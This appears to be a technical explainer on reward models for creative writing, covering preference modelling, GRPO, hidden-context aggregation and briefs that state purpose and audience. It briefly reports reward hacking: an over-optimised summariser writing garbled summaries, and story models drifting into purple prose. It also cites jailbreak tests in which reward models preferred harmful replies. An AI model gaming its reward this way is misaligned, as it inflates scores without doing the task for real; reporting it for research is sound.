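# Purpose-conditioned reward models and rubrics for creative writing

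## How a reward for writing works, and what a stated purpose adds

A reward model is a program that takes a text and returns a number meant to track how good the text is. Developers use these numbers to train language models through reinforcement learning. The language model writes a text, the reward model scores it, and the training software adjusts the language model to make high-scoring texts more likely. A computer can often check whether an answer in mathematics or programming is right, but it can't check a poem or a speech this way, so their scores usually come from people's opinions about which of two texts is better.

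A reward model for writing usually produces a single score, a learned number for "good writing", and its only information about what a text is for comes from the prompt, which often includes very little. For example, someone who types "write something about my grandmother, who kept bees" may need a eulogy to read aloud at a funeral, a bedtime story for a six-year-old, or a piece to send to a literary magazine. A good answer to one of these needs would probably be a poor answer to the others. Several newer methods make the reward depend on the stated purpose, audience and genre. They mostly keep the ordinary reward methods and change the inputs, so this section explains the ordinary methods first.

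### From choices to scores

Two readers who each give a text a mark out of ten may use the scale quite differently. If they say which of two texts is better, they at least answer the same question. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each text a score r and relates the scores to choices by

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

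The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose text A is two hundred plain words that name the grandmother, her village and the jar of honey she left on every doorstep in September. Text B opens on an empty hive in November and never explains where the bees went. If A has a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1 and the sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73, so roughly 73 readers in 100 should pick A. A difference of 2 would give 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference matters, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A score of 1.5 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another text's score.

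Nobody knows the scores beforehand, so the reward model has to learn them. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a text together. For each pair in the data, training computes the probability that the model gave to the choice the reader actually made, and penalises the model by the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

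In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the reader picks A and 1.31 if the reader picks B. The correction to the two scores is nearly three times as strong when the reader picks B. After training on many thousands of pairs, the model can score texts that no reader has compared.

OpenAI demonstrated this in 2020 with summaries of Reddit posts. The company hired about 80 contractors to compare summaries, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. The accompanying paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), reports over 64,000 comparisons. A model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), trained on a reward learned from these comparisons, beat a 12-billion-parameter model that had only imitated human summaries.

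The contractors tended to prefer longer summaries, so the models learned to write summaries of the maximum length allowed, although OpenAI acknowledged that the right length may depend on what a summary is for. Correcting for length lowered the preference for the larger model's summaries from 70% to 65%, so length accounted for a minority of the gain. Still, the reward had learned a preference for length that suits some uses of a summary and not others, and the recorded choices contained nothing that could distinguish those uses.

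### How training uses the score

Once there is a reward, reinforcement learning has to turn it into changes in the writer model, the language model in training. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For one prompt, the writer model produces a group of texts, and the reward model scores each of them. The software then subtracts the group's average from each reward. The result is the text's advantage:

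advantage of text i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G), for a group of G texts.

If six attempts at the grandmother request receive rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, the mean is 0.5. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus that mean. Training makes the wording of the third attempt more likely, because its advantage is +0.4, and the wording of the first less likely, because its advantage is −0.3. The second has an advantage of zero and changes nothing. The software then repeats the process with another prompt, usually with a penalty that keeps the writer model from changing too much from its starting point.

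The original form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which turns the +0.4 into about +1.85. If the six rewards had the same pattern but lay ten times closer together, between 0.47 and 0.54, the divided advantages would be exactly the same. This seems risky for writing, since a gap of a few hundredths between two stories may well be noise. Lambert describes a variant that uses only the mean, as in the formula above, but it gives less weight to prompts on which nearly every attempt fails and one or two succeed, though the model may learn the most from them.

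The signal is also very coarse. Every word of a text gets the same advantage, so a wonderful paragraph and a limp ending in the same story are reinforced or discouraged together. Each text is also scored only against the model's other attempts, so the best of six dull eulogies is still reinforced. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem by adding a human-written story to each group, alongside five by the model. Its training run on short stories took about 48 hours on four GPUs and cost around $400 for computing, plus about $60 for scoring.

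The loop works with any source of reward, so r(text, purpose) can replace r(text) without other changes. Because the loop compares only texts written for the same prompt, a eulogy is never compared with a bedtime story, and one training run can use a strict standard for eulogies and a lenient one for bedtime stories.

### Judges, rubrics and reward hacking

A judge is a language model prompted to score or compare texts. It replaces the human reader or the trained reward model, and needs no additional training. The judge in *Right in the Right Way* (2026), for instance, must choose which of two stories is "better overall for creative writing quality". Its instructions list fit to the writing prompt, coherence, imagery, tension and narrative substance, but don't mention who will read the story or why.

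A rubric is a written list of criteria that a judge (or a person) uses to score a text, often with weights and descriptions of weak and strong work. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines the basic reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. *The Rules of the Game* (Liu, Jin and colleagues) divides that sum by the total of the weights, so that rewards from long and short rubrics stay comparable. Suppose a eulogy fully meets "says who she was to the people in the room", which has weight 3, and half meets "takes under four minutes to read aloud", which has weight 1. Its reward is then (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 4, or 0.875.

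Reward hacking is when the writer model raises its reward without improving the writing. When OpenAI optimised its summariser too heavily against the reward model, its summary of a post by a man wondering whether to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and got worse. Rajendhran and colleagues' stories stayed readable but turned into purple prose, because the criteria for good qualities rewarded richness and at first no criterion penalised too much of it.

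### What purpose, audience and genre change

Writing teachers have standard terms for what the grandmother request leaves out. The University of Illinois Writers Workshop's *Understanding the Rhetorical Situation* defines the audience as the intended readers and the purpose as what the writer wants the text to do, such as change how those readers feel, think or act. It defines the genre as the text's category, based on its form, content and style. A brief combines these with any constraints, such as a word limit or a name that must appear.

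Each part of the brief can change what counts as success. A eulogy is meant to honour one particular woman and comfort people who knew her, so an invented anecdote is a serious fault, even if it is well written. If the magazine piece is fiction, the writer is expected to invent most of it. The audience at the funeral hears the text once and can't go back a line, so short sentences and some repetition help. A six-year-old needs a story with few characters and probably without a detailed account of a swarm attack. A magazine editor may have read forty pieces about grandmothers this year and will notice if another resembles them. Genres also have their own conventions. A bedtime story normally ends with everything safe and quiet, while literary fiction can end with its question still open.

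*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trains a model on creative writing with 13 fixed criteria, which it introduces one after another. Most of them, such as a coherent plot or good pacing, suit nearly any story, but whether "Originality & Unresolved Mystery" is desirable depends on the purpose of the piece. It is a reasonable criterion for a magazine story but a poor one for a eulogy or a bedtime story.

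Readers choosing between the two texts about the bees for a eulogy might prefer A, the plain one, with a score difference r(A) − r(B) of +1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a 73% probability of preferring A. For readers choosing for the magazine, the difference might be −1, which lowers the probability to 27%. A reward model that takes only the prompt and the text can't represent this preference reversal, because the prompt is the same in both cases and the difference has only one value. If the model also receives the brief, the difference can be positive for the eulogy and negative for the magazine.

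School testing adopted a similar arrangement long ago. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils, and NCES's *What Does the NAEP Writing Assessment Measure?* lists three purposes for its 2011 writing tasks: to persuade, to explain and to convey experience, real or imagined. It defines each by an effect on the reader (persuading, for example, should change the reader's view or actions). The tasks test whether students make effective choices for that purpose, according to the abridged 2011 framework of the National Assessment Governing Board, which oversees the test. The board's 2017 framework has a separate preliminary scoring guide for each purpose. All three guides are holistic, meaning that a grader gives one overall mark. So a score can depend on purpose without being split into many parts, and it can also be split into many parts without depending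 on purpose, as with the 13 criteria above.

There is still a fair case for the single score, because much of what makes writing bad, such as muddle and clumsy grammar, is bad under any brief. OpenAI found that its summariser, trained with human feedback only on Reddit posts, also did well on news articles, which suggests that the reward had captured something general about summaries. This was not a hard test, since a summary for a general reader has much the same purpose in both places. A single-score reward model also takes the prompt as input, so when the user writes "for her funeral on Thursday", the model can use that purpose if it learned to do so in training. The gap between the approaches should be widest for requests like the one about the bees, where the prompt gives no indication of the purpose.

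### Four ways to bring the brief in

A conditioned reward model takes the brief, or a set of criteria, as an extra input. *RewardAnything* (2025) defines the task as learning a function S(P, Q, X) that outputs a number, where P is a principle in ordinary language, Q is the prompt and X is the response. The model should also handle principles that were not in its training data, which presumably requires varied data. For scale, *RLBFF* (2025) has about 33,000 principle labels covering 1,414 distinct principles, such as "clarity of guidance" and "avoidance of repetition".

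A per-prompt rubric expresses the purpose through its criteria. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a language model analyses the user's query and writes a rubric, and a judge then scores the response on each item. Every training prompt needs its own rubric, and the work of scoring tends to grow in proportion to the number of criteria, as the survey *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026) notes.

A combined score merges several measures of quality by a fixed rule, called the aggregation. The reward used by Rajendhran and colleagues is partly of this type, since it combines a judge's score for the story with penalties for repetition, wrong length and empty output. Such a reward depends on purpose only if the measures or their weights change with the brief.

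The last option, a judge with explicit criteria, is the quickest to set up. It overlaps with the others, since most rubrics need a judge to apply them. Much of its appeal is its low price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a preference costs a dollar or more from a person and less than a cent from a language model. At those rates, 64,000 comparisons would cost at least $64,000 from people and under $640 from a language model.

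| Method | Takes as input | Outputs | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Prompt and text | One number | Human comparisons (over 64,000 for the summaries of OpenAI) and the training of a reward model |
| Conditioned reward model | Brief or criteria, prompt and text | One number, which can differ between briefs for the same text | Labels under many different criteria (about 33,000 in *RLBFF*) and the training of a reward model |
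| Per-prompt rubric | Prompt and brief to produce the rubric; then rubric and text | A score for each criterion, which a rule turns into one number | One rubric per training prompt, plus judge fees that rise with the number of criteria |
| Combined scores | Text, with the prompt or brief where a measure needs it | Several scores and one merged number | Building each measure, and setting weights for each kind of brief |
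| Judge with criteria | Brief, criteria, and one text or two | A score or a preference, often with reasons | Writing and testing a prompt; no training, but a fee for every call (about $60 per run for Rajendhran and colleagues) |

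## Deciding whether one score for good writing is enough

Before building a reward model that takes a brief as input, a developer should find out how often the brief would change the ranking of two texts. If people who want a eulogy and people who want a magazine story would rank most texts the same way, a single score is easier to build and loses little. Whether one score is enough depends partly on what "good" means and partly on what a reward model learns from readers who had different purposes.

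### Whether a text can simply be good

The philosopher Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that "good" needs a noun to complete it. He sorted adjectives with a logical test. "This is a red book" splits into "this is a book" and "this is red", so he called "red" predicative. "This is a big flea" doesn't split this way, because then a big flea, being an animal, would also be a big animal. Geach called adjectives like "big" attributive, and held that "good" and "bad" are always attributive.

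Geach argued that "there is only being a good or bad so-and-so", and gave the example of a distant car. One person can see that the thing is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, so between them they know it is a red car. They can't discover in this way that it is a good car, because nobody can tell that a thing is good without knowing what kind of thing it is.

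The same holds for the text about the grandmother who kept bees. Being a good eulogy doesn't necessarily make it a good text or a good magazine story. If someone asks readers only which of two texts is better, the question is incomplete, and the readers have to decide for themselves what kind of text to judge them as. Geach thought that "thing" and "event" are too empty to set any standard. Caesar's murder, he wrote, was a bad thing to happen to a living organism but a good fate for a man who wanted to be worshipped as a god. "Text" is less empty, since people write texts to be read, but it sets a much less specific standard than "eulogy".

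"Good" has one meaning, but the standard it sets depends on the noun it describes. That doesn't make it ambiguous or a matter of taste. Geach compared it to "the square of", which has one meaning and gives exactly one result for each number, even though no single multiplier gives the square of every number. A reward of the form r(text, purpose) has much the same structure.

Some merits hold across purposes, since a sentence that loses its subject halfway through is a fault in any text. Geach's view allows for this, because the standards for different kinds of text can overlap. The overlap still matters for a reward model, which mainly has to put texts in the right order. Different standards can rank texts the same way, just as doubling and squaring both keep 1, 2 and 3 in the same order. Geach's argument therefore shows that a single standard can fail, but not how often it does.

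*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) borrows a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen. A value judgment is basic if it is supposed to apply under all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic otherwise. "The lost subject makes this worse" is close to basic, while "the open ending makes this better" is not. Pitis and colleagues suspect that most comparisons people make for training are non-basic, and note that annotators agree on only about 65% of such comparisons. They also built a dataset of preferences that reverse with the context.

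### What a reward model learns from mixed purposes

If readers have different purposes in mind and nobody records them, the training data mixes their choices together. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context. It covers anything that affects the readers' choices but doesn't reach the reward model, such as who the reader was or what they wanted the text for. Let u(a, z) be the value of text a to a reader with hidden context z. The reader picks whichever text has the higher value, and the pooled data then contain only the overall shares:

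p(a, b) = the share of readers for whom u(a, z) > u(b, z), with ties counted as half.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data ranks the texts by Borda count. This is a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter places below it. For pooled comparisons, it amounts to

Borda score of a = the sum of p(a, b) over all rivals b.

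(They use an average instead of a sum, which gives the same ranking.)

The proof requires a finite set of texts, unlimited comparisons with every pair appearing equally often, and a reward model that can give each text any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, since a neural network sees few comparisons per text and has to generalise. The theorem therefore describes what the method tends towards.

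The argument itself is short. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, and at the minimum the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero. For text a, this gives

sum over c ≠ a of [sigmoid(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c)] = 0.

The first term in the brackets is the model's predicted probability that a beats c, and the second is how often a actually beats c. So each text's total predicted wins must equal its actual total, its Borda score. Suppose a has a higher Borda score than b. If r(a) were no higher than r(b), the model would predict no more wins for a than for b, because the sigmoid rises with the score. The totals then couldn't match, so r(a) must be higher than r(b). Developers sometimes add a penalty on large scores, which adds a term λ·r(a) to the sum. That term also rises with the score, so r(a) must still be higher than r(b).

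An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this training amounts to a specific voting rule, even when the designers intend to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

The Borda count is also a text's average percentile. It is the share of texts that the text beats for each purpose, averaged over the purposes. It doesn't reflect how strongly anyone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot for college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A minority needs that information badly. Leaving it out gets the higher Borda count, even though including it would give users more benefit on average.

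Pooling can be harmless if hidden context only adds random noise. The same authors show that the pooled ranking then matches the ranking by average value, provided the noise is drawn independently and from the same distribution for every text (with a mild condition on its shape). Tiredness and careless clicks might add noise of roughly this kind. Differences in purpose don't, because some texts are much better when judged for a funeral, others are much worse, and a text that is tolerable everywhere is hardly affected.

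### A generic text that comes first

Suppose a third of the comparisons come from readers who want a eulogy, a third from readers who want a bedtime story and a third from readers who want a magazine story. Of four texts about the grandmother, E works best as a eulogy, B as a bedtime story and M as a magazine story. The fourth, G, is every reader's second choice. It is generic, with golden honey, gentle hands and a last line about how love outlives us all.

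| Purpose | Best | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eulogy | E | G | B | M |
| Bedtime story | B | G | M | E |
| Magazine story | M | G | E | B |

When G is compared with E, the eulogy readers choose E and the other two groups choose G, so G wins 2/3 of the pooled comparisons. G also wins 2/3 against B and 2/3 against M, which gives it a Borda score of 2. E wins 1/3 of its comparisons against G, 2/3 against B and 1/3 against M, for a score of 4/3. B and M also score 4/3, because the table is symmetric across the three suited texts.

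The Bradley-Terry scores follow from the condition on total wins. By symmetry, the three suited texts share one score, s, and G has another, g. G's predicted wins must add up to 2, so 3 × sigmoid(g − s) = 2. The sigmoid is therefore 2/3, and g − s = ln 2, or about 0.69. Because E and B have the same score, the model predicts an even split between them, although E actually wins 2/3 of the time. No set of single scores can reproduce the pooled preferences, because they form a cycle (E beats B, B beats M and M beats E).

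So the reward model gives its highest score to a text that is best for no purpose. If these four texts formed a group in GRPO, with rewards of 0.69, 0, 0 and 0, the mean would be 0.17. The generic text, G, would have an advantage of +0.52, and each suited text would have −0.17. Training would make G more likely for every request, including the one from the family planning a funeral.

The result doesn't require the purposes to be equally common. G beats two of its three rivals under every purpose, so its Borda score is 2 whatever the mix of purposes. E overtakes G only when eulogies make up more than 60% of the comparisons, assuming the other two purposes split the rest evenly. At 55%, most readers prefer E to G, but the reward model still scores G higher.

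We can't tell from the comparisons how much harm this does. Suppose readers would rate the texts in each row of the table 10, 9, 2 and 0. G then averages 9 and each suited text averages 4, so G would be a sensible choice if one text had to serve everybody. If the ratings were 10, 3, 2 and 0, G would average only 3, the lowest of the four, but every comparison would come out the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many it has.

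They also tested pooling on real data, though from chatbots rather than creative writing. In a dataset from Anthropic, people had judged half of the pairs of replies by which was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained a reward model on each half and another on both together, and the combined model did worse than each of the others on the quality that model was trained to judge. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, the harmlessness model scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7% of cases, the combined model in 25.1% and the helpfulness model in 52.4%. On ordinary prompts, the combined model scored the more helpful reply higher 68.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model.

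### Graders who valued different things

Writing teachers faced the same problem long before reward models. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) studied how readers' opinions differ when nobody controls the grading. They had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives.

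Ninety-four percent of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and no paper received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers' grades was 0.31, so one reader's grades account for only about a tenth of the variation in another's. More than half of the overall variation in grades was random error or individual preference.

Diederich and colleagues then used a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of readers whose grades tended to rise and fall together, and identified five such "schools of thought". Haswell's *Review Essay* (2014) lists the corresponding factors as ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and flavor. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so the groups didn't simply follow profession, and a reader's job would have been a poor guide to what they valued.

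Later scholars, including Haswell in earlier work, criticised the study for reducing the judgment of writing to a few categories. Haswell now defends Diederich, who built a scale from these factors to give teachers who disagreed a common vocabulary, not to give each paper a single score.

The study is strong evidence that capable readers apply different standards when nobody tells them which to use. It is weaker evidence about the effect of purpose, because the researchers didn't ask different readers to grade for different purposes. Some of the disagreement would surely have remained if everyone had graded the papers as, say, letters to a newspaper.

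It also shows how a single score can look more trustworthy than it is. The average score from n readers whose scores correlate at r has a reliability of n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r), by a standard formula in testing, which is about 0.96 for 53 readers at 0.31. Another 53 readers of the same kinds would produce almost the same average ranking, even though any two readers agree only weakly. A reward model trained on many people's choices can likewise predict their average preference very well and still suit few of them.

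Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) found a similar division among readers of fiction in *The Reader is the Metric*. They combined five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a small model that used 17 measurable features, such as sentence length, variety of topics and swings in sentiment, to predict which of two stories the reader preferred. They grouped the readers by which features mattered most. One group, mostly lay readers, cared more about readability and rich vocabulary and syntax. The other, mostly critics and professional writers, cared more about thematic range, rhetorical variety and changes of emotion.

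In one dataset of film synopses, lay readers chose the AI's text over the human's in about 58% of comparisons, while critics did so in 13% of comparisons in another set of synopses. However, the two sets had different human writers and different AI models, and the two groups mostly judged different stories. Some of the apparent difference in taste may therefore come from differences in the texts.

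### The case for a single score

The 1961 study also provides evidence that one score may be enough, since it found "a substantial core of common agreement" about the general merit of the papers. *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (Torgerson and Green, 1950) analysed the grades that 20 readers gave to 38 essays. One large general factor accounted for considerable agreement, and three weak group factors may have been due to chance. For literary work, *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark for judging stories, cites psychology studies in which expert writers agreed closely when they ranked poetry and prose. If two texts differ mostly in general merit, specifying a purpose adds little to the judgment.

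Pooled data is also much easier to collect. A developer with 64,000 comparisons, about as many as OpenAI collected for its summaries, would have only 6,400 for each of ten briefs. A conditioned reward model can share some of what it learns between briefs, so the loss is probably smaller. But websites already hold millions of votes on stories, and hardly any voters recorded what they wanted the story for.

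Much of what makes writing good has also not been put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They trained two models to predict upvotes on stories from a Reddit forum. One received only the results of written criteria and simple programs, and the other also received the story's text. They scored each by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen popular story above a randomly chosen less popular one, where 0.5 is guessing. The criteria model rose from 0.607 with 8 criteria to 0.665 with 144, and its projected limit was 0.668. The full model reached 0.79. Correcting for features unrelated to quality lowered the full model's score towards 0.73, still above the criteria model's projected limit.

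By one study's measure, written criteria capture only 57% of the shared preference in stories rated by crowds. When the full model and the criteria model chose different stories for the same prompt, the crowd's favourite matched the full model's choice about 1.5 times as often as the criteria model's. The study found no gap for best-of lists chosen by experts. A developer may therefore be able to write down most of what matters to editors, but probably not most of what matters to a large crowd.

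This is a good argument against relying on rubrics alone, but a weaker one against using the brief, since a learned reward model can take the brief as an input and still pick up things that nobody can articulate. A side test in the same paper supports pooling more directly. Spangher and colleagues suspected that subgenres with opposite standards might explain the gap, so they built separate criteria models for each subgenre. On the Reddit stories, the gap was 0.126 with separate models and 0.124 with a single one, so knowing the subgenre apparently didn't help. But these readers were all on the same forum looking for something entertaining to read, so they already had much the same purpose.

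How much the shared competence helps depends on the texts. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of texts with no objective differences in quality, so the choice between them was mostly subjective. Ordinary reward models chose the preferred text only 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing, reached 81.8%, though accuracy varied widely by genre. The higher figure suggests that the lack of a brief was not the main problem, since a better kind of model did well on the same task. Still, a model's accuracy on pairs where one text is clumsy is weak evidence of its accuracy on pairs where both are competent.

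A single score is probably enough when all the texts serve one purpose, as with summaries for a single website. It is also reasonable early in training, when the writer model still makes mistakes that any reader would object to. The same is true when users nearly always state their purpose in the prompt and the training comparisons include such prompts. A single score is risky when vague requests serve different purposes and the writer model is already competent.

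### Counting reversals first

Before building anything, a developer can test whether one score is enough by taking pairs of texts written for the same prompt, asking readers to judge each pair under two different briefs, and counting how often the preference reverses. The briefs should be ones that real users have, such as the eulogy and the magazine story. The pairs should come from the better part of the writer model's current output, because those are the texts the reward model will have to rank during further training.

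The raw count would be far too high, because readers also disagree when they have the same brief. Let d be the share of pairs on which two readers with the same brief disagree, and D the share on which two readers with different briefs disagree. If the pairs that truly reverse are about as hard to judge as the others, then

reversal rate = (D − d) / (1 − 2d).

Suppose d is 35%, in line with the 65% agreement that Pitis and colleagues mention, and D is 41%. The reversal rate is then 0.06 / 0.30, or 20%, whereas simply counting disagreements would give 41%.

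The small difference between D and d makes this estimate imprecise. With 400 pairs and single readers, its standard error is about 11 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 5% when the estimate is 20%. If every pair were equally hard to judge, using panels of five readers who decide by majority would lower d to about 15% and the standard error to about 4 points. Real panels will do somewhat worse, because some pairs are nearly tied. The test needs two panels under one brief, to measure d, and one under the other, which makes 400 × 3 × 5 = 6,000 judgments. At a dollar each, the low end of Lambert's estimate for human preferences, they would cost $6,000.

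The reversal rate limits how accurate a single score can be. If two briefs are equally common and the prompt doesn't distinguish them, a single score ranks each reversed pair correctly under one brief and incorrectly under the other, so its best possible accuracy is 1 minus half the reversal rate. If 4% of pairs reverse, ignoring the brief lowers accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, and better ordinary data would probably help more. If 40% reverse, the loss is 20 points, and more pooled data will not recover it.

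Developers who already have comparisons but no briefs can get a rougher indication from them. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each text an average value and a spread instead of one number. From these they calculate

r² = variance of the averages / (variance of the averages + average of the squared spreads).

A low r² means that much of the variation in value comes from information the model isn't given. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. Differences in either purpose or taste can lower r², so a low value is more useful as a reason to run the reversal test than as a replacement for it.

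The authors also used the spread to make the reward cautious, by scoring each reply near the bottom of its range. In another version of the method, this cut the preference for harmful replies to 13.4%. The same caution could easily backfire for writing, because the text with the best worst case is often a generic one that nobody hates, like G in the example above.

The reversal test is worth repeating as the writer model improves, because the faults that every reader dislikes should disappear first. Pairs of texts will then differ more often in ways that suit one brief but not another.

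## Stating the purpose, or inferring it

If the reversal test shows that the brief often changes which text readers prefer, the reward model needs the brief as input. Users rarely write a full brief, so someone has to supply the missing parts or a program has to infer them. A reward model given the wrong brief can do worse than one given no brief.

### What a brief should contain

A full brief for the grandmother request might be: "A eulogy for my grandmother, which I'll read aloud at her funeral on Thursday to about forty relatives and neighbours. Under four minutes. Everything in it has to be true. Mention the honey on the doorsteps, and leave out her last illness." This covers the purpose, audience, genre and constraints. It also identifies the speaker, which matters because a neighbour couldn't read out "she taught me to light the smoker when I was five", however good the line is.

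A fact belongs in the brief if changing it could reverse a choice between two competent texts. Whether children will be at the funeral might matter, for example, but whether forty or sixty people come probably doesn't. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether chatbots apply what they remember about a user at the right times. The categories it varied make a useful checklist: the user's companions, occasion, time constraints, role, resources, physical state and emotional state, and the beneficiary, meaning the person the answer is for. Its requests concern everyday matters such as which coffee to order, but most of the list carries over to writing, where the beneficiary is often not the person typing.

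It seems best for the brief to cover the facts of the situation and leave the definition of good writing to what the reward model has learned. Spangher and colleagues found that the preferences people struggle to put into words tend to concern work that is novel, clearly written and surprising. They also found that preference models that put more emphasis on written criteria lost more of these preferences.

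### Where the brief can come from

The user's own words are the best source, since only the user knows why they want the text. Even an incomplete request contains clues. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) studied this with a flight-booking game. If a customer asks for "the JetBlue flight" when "the expensive flight" would pick out the same one, the airline probably matters to them. The paper's model used the wording as well as the choice, and predicted the right flights in new situations with 12% better relative accuracy than models that treated the words only as a description of the choice. In a writing request, the past tense in "my grandmother, who kept bees" may be a clue that she has died, although it could also mean that she stopped keeping bees.

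Developers can also put the purpose in a system prompt, a standing instruction that applies to every conversation. A website for funeral speeches can state its purpose there once. A general chatbot can't, but it can ask the user, guess from the prompt, or infer a profile from the user's past choices. A profile saves the user the time of answering a question, but it describes the person rather than the text they need today.

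A purpose that the user stated much earlier in the conversation may need repeating. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), Claude 3 Sonnet followed a user's stated preference at most 12% of the time on each of ten topics. With a reminder in the prompt, it did so 59% to 96% of the time. That model is old, but restating the purpose right beside the text takes little effort.

### Two sources of error

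Pitis and colleagues tested how well language models judge texts when the purpose is explicit. There was still little published research on this in 2024. They split the task into two steps, first finding the context (their term for information like the brief) and then judging the texts given that context. They justify the split with a short piece of algebra.

Let c be the true brief and g the brief that the model guesses. T(c) is the true difference in value between texts A and B under the true brief, and M(c) is the model's estimate of that difference. The model doesn't know c, so it acts on M(g), and its error is |T(c) − M(g)|. Subtracting M(c) and adding it back changes nothing:

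T(c) − M(g) = [T(c) − M(c)] + [M(c) − M(g)].

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

|T(c) − M(g)| ≤ |T(c) − M(c)| + |M(c) − M(g)|.

The total error is therefore at most the error in judging under the right brief plus the error from guessing the wrong one. Suppose the request is really for a eulogy, and the plain text A is better than the literary text B by 1. The model would estimate A's advantage as +0.8 for a eulogy and −0.9 for a magazine story. If it guesses "magazine", its error is 1.9, of which 0.2 comes from judging and 1.7 from guessing. A wrong guess adds no error if it leaves the estimate unchanged, as when the model guesses "memorial service" and still estimates +0.8.

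A prompt may also leave several purposes open. Let p(z) be the true probability of brief z given the prompt, and q(z) the model's estimate of that probability. The true difference is the average of T(z) weighted by p, and the model's estimate is the average of M(z) weighted by q. Adding and subtracting the sum of p(z)·M(z) gives

error ≤ sum of p(z)·|T(z) − M(z)| + sum of |M(z)|·|p(z) − q(z)|.

Suppose 80% of people who send the bee prompt want a eulogy and 20% want a magazine story, for which A is worse by 1. The true average is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. A model that assigns the two purposes equal probability gets 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.9 = −0.05, so it scores the wrong text slightly higher. Its error is 0.65. The bound is 0.69, the sum of 0.18 for judging and 0.51 for guessing the purpose.

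The bound holds for any numbers, so it can't show that the split makes a reward model more accurate. It does show that if a model judges well under a known brief, the remaining problem is to infer the brief. How much this helps depends on how specific the brief is. With no brief, there is nothing to infer and all the error is in the judging. If the "brief" simply names the better text, judging is trivial, but inferring the brief is as hard as the original problem. Pitis and colleagues suspect a smooth trade-off between these extremes.

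### A dataset in which every preference reverses

The split is only useful if models can judge well under a known brief. To test this, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset called Reasonable Preference Reversal, or RPR. They began with 42,000 chatbot prompts that have no single correct answer. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two good responses and two criteria, with each criterion favouring a different response. The criteria had to be ones that real people might reasonably hold, and couldn't be simple opposites such as "short" and "detailed".

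GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a scenario of up to 100 words for each criterion, in which someone would care about the criterion but which didn't mention it. After each stage, it checked the results and discarded those that failed. The final dataset has 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. Each pair contains two examples, for a total of over 20,000.

One prompt is for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first criterion is whether the essay gives verified facts about nutrition and history, and its scenario describes a student finishing a project for a nutrition class. The second is whether the essay covers the economic impact on the food industry, for a student entering a business competition. One response covers vitamin C and the Canadian inventor of Hawaiian pizza, and the other covers sales and supply chains.

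Each pair of responses appears in two examples with different contexts, and each response is the better one in exactly one of them. A model that doesn't see the context will prefer the same response both times, so it scores 50%.

| Model | No context | With the criterion | With the scenario | Multifaceted Bench, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 52% | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
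| Mistral reward model (7B) | 51% | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 51% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |

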